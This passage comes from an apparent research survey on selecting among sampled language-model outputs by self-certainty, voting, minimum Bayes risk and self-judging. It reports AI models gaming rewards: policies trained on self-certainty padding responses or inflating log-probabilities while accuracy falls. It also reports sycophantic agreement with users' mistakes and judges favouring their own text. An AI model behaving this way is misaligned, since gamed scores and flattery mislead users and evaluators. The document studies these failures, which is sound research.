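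Kang and colleagues also report that a single response with a spuriously high self-certainty score can win. When they chose the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. This is probably because larger samples contain more wrong answers that appear only once. The average for such an answer is a single score, which can by chance exceed the more stable average of a common answer. Khalaf and colleagues' comparison with the winner's curse fits this case as well as it fits reward models.

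### Does self-certainty resist padding?

Kang and colleagues conclude from the flat line on LiveBench-Math that models cannot manipulate self-certainty by writing longer but meaningless reasoning. The data don't establish this, because they come from ordinary samples of a policy that was never rewarded for self-certainty and so was not trained to find padding that raises the score. A direct test would append a repeated sentence or an empty paragraph of "checking" to stored responses and rescore them. If the padded copies outrank the originals, selection will prefer padding whenever the policy happens to write it.

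The plot also combines responses to different questions, although a selector only compares responses to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. Suppose a policy answers one question correctly nine times out of ten, and all ten responses get a score of 1. It answers another question correctly once out of ten, and all ten responses get a score of 0. Across all twenty responses, the AUROC, which is the chance that a correct response outscores an incorrect one with ties counted as half, is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, the same as random guessing, so the score is useless for selection.

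Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of comparison on five reasoning models, with competition maths and graduate-level science questions. They used a version of self-certainty that averages only over the 20 most probable tokens:

top-20 self-certainty at position i = −(1/20) Σ log pᵢ(j), over the 20 tokens with the highest pᵢ(j).

This leaves out the far tail of the vocabulary, so it differs from Kang and colleagues' measure. Its AUROC within a question averaged 0.615, with 0.672 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. Entropy averaged 0.532 and the log-probability of the top token 0.528. Self-certainty was better at ranking questions by how often the model gets them right, with a comparable score of 0.733. The gap between the highest and the twentieth-highest logit, which is closely related to self-certainty, had an AUROC of 0.799 when all responses were pooled, because 99% of the pairs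 being compared came from different questions. Counting only pairs from the same question lowered it to 0.583. Kang and colleagues also pooled questions when they found a clear separation between correct and incorrect responses, so some of that separation probably reflects question difficulty.

Self-certainty also depends on the kind of text. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first, presumably because the start of a word largely determines the rest. A response that sets out its reasoning in formulas and lists can therefore outscore one that gives the same reasoning in plain sentences. Selecting by self-certainty can thus introduce stylistic biases like those of reward models, even though no one trained the score to have them. Leaving the later pieces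 of words out of the score did not reliably improve the ranking. On average, scoring only the end of the response worked better than scoring all of it, perhaps because the policy commits to an answer there.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found a length effect in the other direction. She drew 16 responses to each of 500 maths problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each response's score was its lowest average top-20 self-certainty over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. Responses with longer reasoning scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.53 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and −0.75 on GSM8K. Preferring shorter responses separated correct from incorrect ones at least as well as the score did, with an AUROC of 0.715 against 0.585 on MATH-500 and 0.636 against 0.625 on GSM8K. Once she removed the part of the score that length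 explains, its AUROC was 0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, no better than chance.

Most of this comes from taking the minimum, since a longer response gives the average more chances to dip. Plain average self-certainty, which is closer to what Kang and colleagues used, was almost unrelated to length among correct responses on MATH-500 (−0.08) but fell with length on GSM8K (−0.50). Padding would have lowered a response's score on these problems, which somewhat supports Kang and colleagues. But the score also favored shorter responses, which did no harm here because they were more often correct. The MATH-500 figures have wide error margins because they come from only 31 problems with both correct and incorrect responses.

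To test whether self-certainty depends on sound reasoning, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, drew 10 responses per question from three models and randomly shuffled the steps of each response before scoring it. Shuffling lowered the accuracy of selection by self-certainty by 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points across five benchmarks. Scoring the responses with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Kim and Kim infer that these scores track fluency, meaning how predictable each sentence is, and depend very little on whether one step follows from another.

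Their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They report an average loss below 1 point for the three measures they tested, but their tables show average losses of up to 5 points, and for one model the loss with the small scorer was 19 points on the science questions. A 3-point loss is also large compared with the gain from selection, which was 5.5 points on MATH when Kang and colleagues used 8 samples. Much of the signal remains after shuffling, but evidently not all of it.

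Training removes the condition that the padding claim depends on. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that a 3-billion-parameter policy rewarded only for self-certainty wrote much longer responses than the same policy rewarded for correct answers, with similar accuracy on maths. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on two other small models in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. *Know When to Explore* (2025) rescaled its certainty reward within each group of responses to stop the model from earning reward just by producing extreme log-probabilities.

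### What preference tuning does to the probabilities

For a policy tuned by RLHF, a short formula shows how the reward model's influence reaches the token probabilities. Suppose training maximizes the average reward r(y) minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀. The policy that does this best gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so for any one prompt

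log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant.

Selecting by total log-probability from such a policy is the same as selecting by the initial policy's log-probability plus the reward model's score divided by β. With β = 0.1, one point of reward counts as much as ten units of log-probability. If the reward model overrates long or flattering text, selecting by likelihood reproduces that error. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the formula only describes a tendency.

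*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why tuned models are so confident with an example of two possible responses. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model puts the reward difference at log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the policy gives A and B equal probability before tuning and β = 0.1, tuning raises the odds of A to 1.5¹⁰ to 1, a probability of 98%. According to the paper, DPO should have the same optimum, and policies of this kind should be poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated policy, for example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct.

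*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no such tuning, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. A poorly calibrated model can still provide a useful selection signal. If tuning multiplied every logit by the same factor, the policy would become overconfident, but the gap between the highest and twentieth-highest logits would still rank responses in the same order. The reward term in the formula is a more serious problem for selection because it can change that order.

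Tuning also leaves less variation for these measures to select on. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It compares base and tuned Llama models on tasks from exam questions to story writing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) summarizes the work as showing that tuning sharply concentrates probability early in a response, and that chain-of-thought reasoning extends the effect to later positions. Responses to the same prompt then tend to be similar, and small differences in score determine which one is selected.

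Reasoning training may make the signal less reliable on the questions where selection could help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites one study in which chain-of-thought reasoning raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, and another in which reasoning-trained models became more overconfident the longer they reasoned. Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on one reasoning model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. With 64 samples, in a single trial, self-certainty gained 2.7 points over an unselected answer, while majority vote gained 6.2.

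With both the tuned policy and the model from before preference tuning, one can check how much of the ranking comes from the tuning. The formula implies that the tuned model's total log-probability minus the earlier model's equals r(y)/β plus a constant. If that difference rises with length, list formatting or agreement with the user among responses to the same prompt, part of the likelihood comes from the old reward model's bias toward those features. Ranking the same stored responses by the earlier model's probabilities avoids that bias, although the biases toward brevity and repetition remain.

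## Selecting by agreement among samples

Agreement among samples requires neither token probabilities nor a separate scorer, so a selector can use it even when a model returns only text. The method assumes that correct responses resemble one another and that wrong responses differ in how they are wrong.

### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest version. They first show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). They then sample m responses, extract the final answer aᵢ from each, ignore the reasoning, and keep the answer with the most votes:

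selected answer = the a that maximizes Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to it. It therefore avoids the problem that made the most probable translation an empty one. A policy may reach 18 through thousands of differently worded solutions, each with a tiny probability, and their combined probability can exceed that of one short, likely response that ends in 24.

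PaLM-540B, a pretrained model without preference tuning, scored 56.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Voting over 40 samples per question raised its accuracy to 74.4%. A much weaker model with 20 billion parameters improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability of its response, but nearly all of the gain came from counting votes. Weights based on the average log-probability made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave all its responses similar averages. Weights based on the total probability cut accuracy to 59.9%, presumably because short responses then dominate. When they averaged the normalized weights for each answer instead of adding them, accuracy fell to 22.1%, probably for the same reason that Kang and colleagues' averages of self-certainty failed.

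Counting votes also gives no advantage to padding or praise, because each response gets one vote regardless of its length or tone. The selector still has to choose which response with the winning answer to show the user. If a reward model makes that choice, its biases affect the selection again. A random choice among those responses gives one about as long as the policy's usual responses.

### When the most common answer is wrong

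As the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the policy's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the Qwen model and 65.7% for the Llama model. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

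The count of harmed questions makes the damage sound worse than it is because it includes small losses. If 2% of samples are correct and a wrong answer wins every vote, the question counts as harmed although its accuracy fell by only 2 points. But the Qwen model lost 47 points on its worst question, so at least 47% of its samples there must have been correct and a single wrong answer must have been even more common. On such questions, drawing more samples lowers accuracy, which is overoptimization without a learned scorer.

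High agreement did not reliably identify these questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time for the Qwen model and 28.6% for the Llama model. The Llama model did better on its low-agreement questions, which Bahuguna does not explain. He fixed his prediction about the rate of harm before he examined 151 of the questions, and a workshop accepted that part of the paper.

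A later part, which no reviewer saw, suggests that measuring the model's confidence in dissenting samples would not help. When a sample from the Qwen model disagreed with the most common answer, its answer letter still had median odds of more than 700 million to one over the next most likely letter. By that point, the written reasoning had already committed the model to its answer.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that voting turned a correct greedy answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of maths prompts in two model families with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In one setting, a compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, voting lost more correct answers than it gained and scored 3 points below greedy decoding. Results on models this small are weak evidence about much stronger ones, which less often favor a wrong answer on such problems.

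### Asking the model which response agrees most

Exact-match voting needs answers that a program can compare. Two summaries of a report may say the same thing in different words, and each would then receive only one vote. Instead of counting votes, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put several sampled responses, usually 8, into one prompt and ask the model that generated them to pick the one most consistent with the others.

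Universal self-consistency nearly ties with ordinary voting on tasks where voting also works. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with universal self-consistency, 90.4% with voting and 85.7% with greedy decoding. Voting doesn't work on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because there are no fixed answers to count. Universal self-consistency raised the share of answers there that a trained judge model rated truthful from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

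The model's choice matched the vote more often than it was correct, which supports Chen and colleagues' premise that consistency is easier to judge than correctness. Shuffling the responses five times moved GSM8K accuracy by only about 0.3 points. GSM8K accuracy fell when the model chose among 16 responses instead of 8. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model handles long prompts poorly and counts imperfectly.

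The instruction acts as the similarity measure, and a small change to it changes what the model selects. When Chen and colleagues asked for the "most detailed" summary instead of the most consistent one, scores for word overlap with human summaries rose by up to 2.2 points on both government reports and television transcripts. BERTScore, another measure, did not change on the transcripts. Asking for detail is close to asking for length, and word overlap is a weak check on length because a longer summary has more chances to match.

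Even with the original instruction, factors other than agreement can affect the model's choice. When several answers tied for the most votes, ordinary voting took the first in the list, whereas the model's choice could depend on the format of the responses. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) lists judge bias among the method's drawbacks, along with the need for an extra pass over all the responses.

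### Minimum Bayes risk selection

Minimum Bayes risk selection states the similarity measure openly. The method comes from speech recognition and machine translation, where "risk" means the expected loss from choosing a given output. If similarity is the opposite of loss, the best response y has the highest expected similarity to what the policy π would write:

expected similarity of y = Σ π(y′)·u(y, y′), summed over all possible responses y′.

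The function u, called the utility function, gives a number for how similar two responses are. No program can sum over all possible texts, so the selector uses the n samples both as candidates and as stand-ins for the whole distribution:

score of yᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ).

It then keeps the response with the highest score. If u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, a response's score is its answer's share of the votes, so self-consistency is a special case. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) describes earlier work that applies the same idea to open-ended text, scoring each response by the sum of its similarities to the others.

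Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that this formula treats the policy's own distribution as a good substitute for the distribution of the texts one wants, an assumption few studies examine. If the policy is usually wrong in the same way, the response with the highest expected similarity is a typical wrong one.

As n grows, each response's average similarity to the samples approaches its expected similarity, which is a fixed number. The method then behaves like ordinary best-of-n selection with that number as the signal, and it can have the same problems as selection with any other signal. It also requires much more computation, because 128 samples need 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons.

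An example shows how much the choice of u matters. Suppose a policy answers "What are the benefits of exercise?" three times. The first response lists two benefits, the second lists those two and one more, and the third lists those three and three more. Precision is the share of a candidate's items that also appear in the response it is compared with. Recall is the share of that response's items that also appear in the candidate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives each candidate's average over all three samples, including itself.

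| Candidate | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 benefits | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 3 benefits | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 6 benefits | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The selector keeps the shortest response when the utility function is precision, the longest when it is recall, and the middle one when it is F1, all from the same set of samples. Nobody has checked whether any of the benefits are real.

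### The similarity measure brings its own bias

Müller and Sennrich (2021) found the same effect in real translations in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained translation models for several language pairs, drew up to 100 samples per sentence and selected among them with different utility functions. These included BLEU, which emphasizes precision, and chrF, which measures overlap in character sequences and has a setting that shifts the weight between precision and recall. The table gives the average number of tokens per translation.

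| | Azerbaijani–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 15.54 | 20.19 |
| One random sample | 15.15 | 19.99 |
| Selected with chrF, weighted to precision | 12.99 | 18.02 |
| Selected with BLEU | 14.41 | 19.55 |
| Selected with chrF, weighted to recall | 15.88 | 20.89 |
| Selected with recall-weighted chrF, made symmetric | 14.16 | 19.40 |

Moving the weight from precision to recall made the selected Azerbaijani–English translations 22% longer. Random samples were closer in length to the human translations than most of the selected translations were. Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the length bias by comparing each pair of translations in both directions and taking the harmonic mean of the two scores, but the selected translations were still shorter than the human ones.

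They also found that selection favored common words, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a translation that uses it matches the others less well. By the same logic, a response that includes a correct detail most samples omit would score lower for it under a precision-weighted measure.

Selecting by agreement helped against errors that appeared in only some samples. Müller and Sennrich planted copies of the source sentence in the training data. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search produced copies about half of the time, while minimum Bayes risk selection did so less than 10% of the time. Selection also reduced hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the source. On ordinary test data, it was close to beam search in quality but no better.

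Quality rose steadily with the number of samples, but the evaluation may have overstated the gains from selection, because the best utility function for each evaluation metric was closely related to that metric. The rise may therefore be weaker evidence against overoptimization than it seems.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that possibility with human raters in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro for 14 language pairs. They used 12 metrics as utility functions, including learned metrics such as MetricX and the COMET family, which are trained on human ratings of translations. They also selected with quality-estimation metrics, which score a translation against the source text alone, as a reward model scores a response against its prompt.

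Every utility function improved its own metric most. Selecting with MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.66. The score from XCOMET-XXL, another learned metric, also rose from 82.3 to 85.5, which seemed to support the gain independently. But the chrF score, which only compares characters, fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

For the human evaluation, Kovacs and colleagues took 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Raters used professional-style error annotation to score every translation from 0 to 25, with lower scores better, and the same rater judged all translations of a passage. Selection with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although those translations had scored significantly better on other learned metrics.

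For Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX lowered the score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the score for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. One Chinese sentence meant that the seller had not shipped an item yet and would do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock. The MetricX utility compares a candidate with the other samples but not with the source, so Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the utility favors fluent mistakes that many samples share.

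They addressed this by ranking the 128 translations with each of several metrics and keeping the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination used learned and overlap-based metrics whose licences allow commercial use. Human raters scored it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. Results varied by type of text within a language pair. For Chinese reviews, the error score was 2.06, against 2.28 for greedy decoding and 2.93 for MetricX alone, but for English–German news it was 2.16, against 1.95 for greedy decoding. Another method reduces computation by first cutting the pool to 32 candidates with quality-estimation metrics and comparing only those.

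Combining metrics works to the extent that they have different faults. In the example about the seller, two metrics gave the wrong translation high scores, but low scores from two other learned metrics outweighed them. Metrics trained on the same human ratings could share a fault, and averaging would not remove it.

Some caution is due because each translation had only one rater, and earlier studies with human raters found that selection with a single metric did beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that greedy translations have since become so fluent that selection has little left to improve. If so, the metrics' faults now matter more, and a stronger policy does not make a learned utility function safer. A learned similarity measure carries the same risk as a reward model, and evaluating its selections with a related metric hides the damage.

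### What a vote does to a bias in most samples

Even with a perfect similarity measure, one problem would remain in the samples themselves. Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question while stating a mistaken view, and each sample independently sides with the mistake with probability p. For odd n, the probability that a majority vote of n samples endorses the mistake is the sum of C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all k above n/2, with C(n, k) as defined earlier.

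| Share of samples that side with the mistake | Vote of 3 | Vote of 9 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |

If each sample has a 70% chance of making the same mistake, a majority vote of nine selects that mistake about 90% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote selects it about 27% of the time. Voting strengthens a bias that most samples share and weakens one that only a minority share, and adding samples increases either effect.

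When there are more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can win the vote without a majority. If 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, 35% give the correct one and the rest are scattered among other answers, a vote over enough samples will nearly always select the wrong answer.

The average over prompts can hide these effects. Suppose that 70% of samples endorse the user's mistake on half of the prompts, and 40% do on the other half. On average, a single sample endorses the mistake 55% of the time, and a vote of nine does so 58% of the time. But voting raises the rate by 20 points on the first half of the prompts and lowers it by 13 on the second. If only a third of the prompts are of the first kind, voting lowers the average slightly, from 50% to 48%. A tester with a stored pool of responses can estimate p for each prompt and calculate what a vote will do before running one.

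Length works differently because there is no majority length among the samples. A consensus measure that favors neither long nor short responses tends to select one near the middle of the policy's range. If preference tuning has moved that middle from about 100 words to about 200, the measure will avoid the extremes but still select a response of about 200 words.

### How preference tuning puts a bias into most samples

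Tuning can turn a weak human preference into near unanimity among samples. In the earlier example from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, a response that 60% of people preferred had a 98% probability after tuning. If the preferred response is the one that agrees with the user, almost every sample will agree with the user, and voting won't correct this.

*Firm or Fickle?* (2025) traces the evidence for sycophancy from early evaluations of RLHF-trained models to later work that found it in AI assistants already in public use. Preference tuning is not the only cause. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that in Google's PaLM models, sycophancy on questions without a correct answer grew with model size and instruction tuning, which trains a model on example tasks and involves no human comparisons. The same models agreed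 with false sums when the user endorsed them, even if they could identify the sums as wrong.

Whether the biased samples form a majority probably depends on the type of question. Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond when a user suggests a wrong answer. One reward model built on Llama switched to the wrong answer on 75.6% of school maths problems but only 26.5% of questions in a factual set. A policy tuned against this reward model could side with the user in most samples on maths and in few on facts. Voting would then increase the bias on maths and reduce it on facts. Fein and colleagues measured reward models rather than policies, so this is a prediction to test.

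Dropping the separate reward model during tuning does not prevent such biases. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and related methods also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

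The policies' win rate rose and then fell as their KL divergence from the starting policy grew. When the penalty was weak, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but their curve for best-of-n selection fitted about as well. The smallest model's win rate started to decline almost at once. The largest model's declined later, and barely or not at all with IPO. GPT-4, the judge, is a language model and may share some of the policies' biases, but a preference for long answers would tend to hide a decline caused by length.

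Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which responses kept getting longer during DPO training after their quality had stopped improving. To measure how closely tuning followed length in their own tests, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the length of responses to new prompts to the log-ratio of the tuned policy's probability to the starting policy's, which serves as the reward score in DPO. Length explained more of the variation in this log-ratio in smaller models and under stronger penalties. Adding a correction for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that these methods exploit.

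The loss function is part of the cause. Suppose that one person prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. The DPO loss depends only on how much training has changed the log-probability of A relative to that of B, and with these contradictory votes it is lowest when both have changed equally. A policy that gives A and B half of the probability each meets this condition, but so does one that gives almost all of the probability to C, which no one has rated. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

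### Voting against planted mistakes

Few studies appear to have tested voting directly on sycophantic policies. *MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is about a different remedy but includes a majority vote over five responses as a baseline. The researchers gave three reasoning models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer planted in the prompt. The planted answer took the form of the user's own suggestion, leaked metadata, a validation function, or information from unauthorized access. They report the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with and without the vote on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

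| Form of the planted answer | Accuracy without a vote | Accuracy with a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Unauthorized access | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Validation function | 46.3% | 44.5% |
| Leaked metadata | 41.6% | 35.5% |

Averaged over the four forms, accuracy was 39.3% without the vote and 39.0% with it. This would be expected if the planted answer was the most common one on some questions but not on others, though Hu and colleagues do not report the shares for individual questions that would confirm it. The figures have no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise.

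Even where the vote helped, much of the bias remained. Across the three models, the voted answer matched the user's wrong suggestion on 38% of MMLU questions and 42% of GPQA questions. Some of those matches would have occurred without any suggestion. But by Hu and colleagues' measure of misled responses, 29% of the MMLU answers that were correct on the plain prompt changed to the user's suggested answer when it was added.

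Repeating this test on another policy requires the same questions with and without the user's mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a public dataset with both versions, including 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The dataset also contains prompts that challenge the model after it has answered.

### Samples from more than one model

A vote strengthens whatever most samples share, so one remedy is to draw the samples from several models. Daheim and colleagues extend minimum Bayes risk selection in this way, either by comparing every response with every other or by scoring the responses against each model's samples separately and adding the scores. With four models and 32 samples from each, the first method needs 128² = 16,384 comparisons. Daheim and colleagues give the number for the second as 4 × 32² = 4,096. Neither method requires token probabilities. Performance improved with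 the number of models, and the improvement correlated strongly with how much the models' predictions differed.

Sampling from several models could reduce sycophancy in the two-answer vote. If all nine samples come from a policy that sides with a mistaken user 70% of the time, the vote selects the wrong answer 90% of the time. If three samples come from that policy and six from two other models that do so 40% of the time, this falls to 50%. Using only the two better models would lower it further, but that requires knowing which models are better.

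The calculation also assumes that the models err independently. Models tuned on similar preference data may side with the same users on the same questions, and Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A version of the policy from before preference tuning is a useful source of samples because it lacks whatever that tuning added. Its responses may be worse in other ways, so the combined vote still has to outperform the tuned policy's vote alone on an independent measure.

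## Letting the model judge its own samples

Voting counts how often an answer appears without checking whether it is right. A policy can instead grade its own samples, which works on open-ended text and could identify a correct answer that only one sample reached. The risk is that the policy has the same gaps in knowledge when it grades as when it writes.

### Scoring, comparing and picking from a list

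To score responses separately, the selector shows the judge one at a time and asks for a rating, for example from 1 to 5. Many responses then get the same rating. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, avoided most ties by reading the probability the judge gives to each of the five numbers and averaging:

score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5).

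If the judge gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.3. A response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 4.4, although the judge would most likely print "4" for both. Scoring n responses takes n calls, one for each response, so no response can gain an advantage from its position in the prompt. But the scores can carry little information. When Panickssery and colleagues used this method, Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries written by other models, people and itself.

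In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses labeled A and B, and the selector compares the probabilities the judge assigns to the two letters. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes a constant preference for one position. Let q be the log-odds by which the judge favors response y₁ over y₂ on content, and let b be the extra log-odds for whichever response comes first. The log-odds of choosing y₁ are q + b when it comes first and q − b when it comes second. The choice reverses exactly when b is larger in size than q, so position outweighed content for Llama 2 in about nine pairs out of ten. Even then, the average probability of choosing y₁ is above one half whenever q is positive, so averaging still picks the response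 the judge favors on content. Without the probabilities, the selector has only two contradictory verdicts and must record a tie. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models and found contradictory verdicts in more than 45% of cases.

Comparing every pair of 16 responses in both orders takes 240 calls. A knockout tournament takes 30, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response.

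The method that needs the fewest model calls puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the judge to pick one, as universal self-consistency does. The pick may depend on the order of the responses, and eight responses can appear in 40,320 orders. A selector can rotate the list so that each response appears once in every position, which takes eight calls instead of one. Shuffling the list hardly changed average accuracy in the tests of universal self-consistency, but the judge was asked to pick the most consistent response, which may be easier than picking the best. Average accuracy can also stay level while the picks on individual questions change, so a tester should record how often the pick changes.

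### How far judges favor their own text

A model may rate its own text highly because the text is good, so measuring self-preference requires an outside estimate of quality. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without naming the writers. All three favored their own, most strongly against human-written summaries. Hired annotators made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. They preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, while GPT-4 chose its own much more often.

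Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. When people had voted for GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When they had voted for the other reply, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42.5%). The difference, 0.52, is their bias score for GPT-4, the highest among the eight models they tested. Three small models had slightly negative scores.

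Errors in the votes can inflate this score. GPT-4's replies won 88% of the votes, so a small share of mistaken votes would account for many of the 278 losses. If 5% of the votes had gone to the worse reply at random, a judge that always picked the better reply would still score about 0.37.

Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced human votes with the combined verdict of three outside models. They measured how much a judge favors its own responses by taking the share of comparisons in which it picks its own response and subtracting the share in which the outside models pick it. The outside models agreed with human judges 74% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. Small judges had by far the highest scores. Against responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a Qwen judge with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and one with 14 billion scored 2.1.

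On this measure, an incompetent judge can appear to prefer its own responses. A judge that chose at random would pick its own response half the time. If the outside models picked that response 8% of the time, the judge would score 42 points without favoring its own text.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing each judge's choices when one of the responses was its own with its choices when neither was. Two strong models scored the responses of 20 other models to 100 prompts on a 10-point scale, and two responses counted as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged equally good pairs of both kinds. A choice counted only if the judge made it again when the order of the responses was reversed.

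| Judge | Chose its own response | Chose a given response by another model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three showed no clear bias. Neither the quality of a model's responses nor its skill at spotting a clearly better response predicted a small bias. The middle column also measures the effect of order. Each pair whose verdict stays the same in both orders has one winner, so the share of such pairs is about twice the figure shown, or 87% for LongCat. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the figure was 0.7%, so its verdict depended on order in nearly every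 pair.

The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), so some pairs were probably not equal. The direction of the bias may also depend on the material. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on medical questions every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of other writers 73.5% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose linearly with recognition. When the researchers attached false names to the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored whichever summary carried their own name in one of two datasets. There was no clear effect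 in the other dataset or for Llama 2. The researchers say that the correlation alone does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

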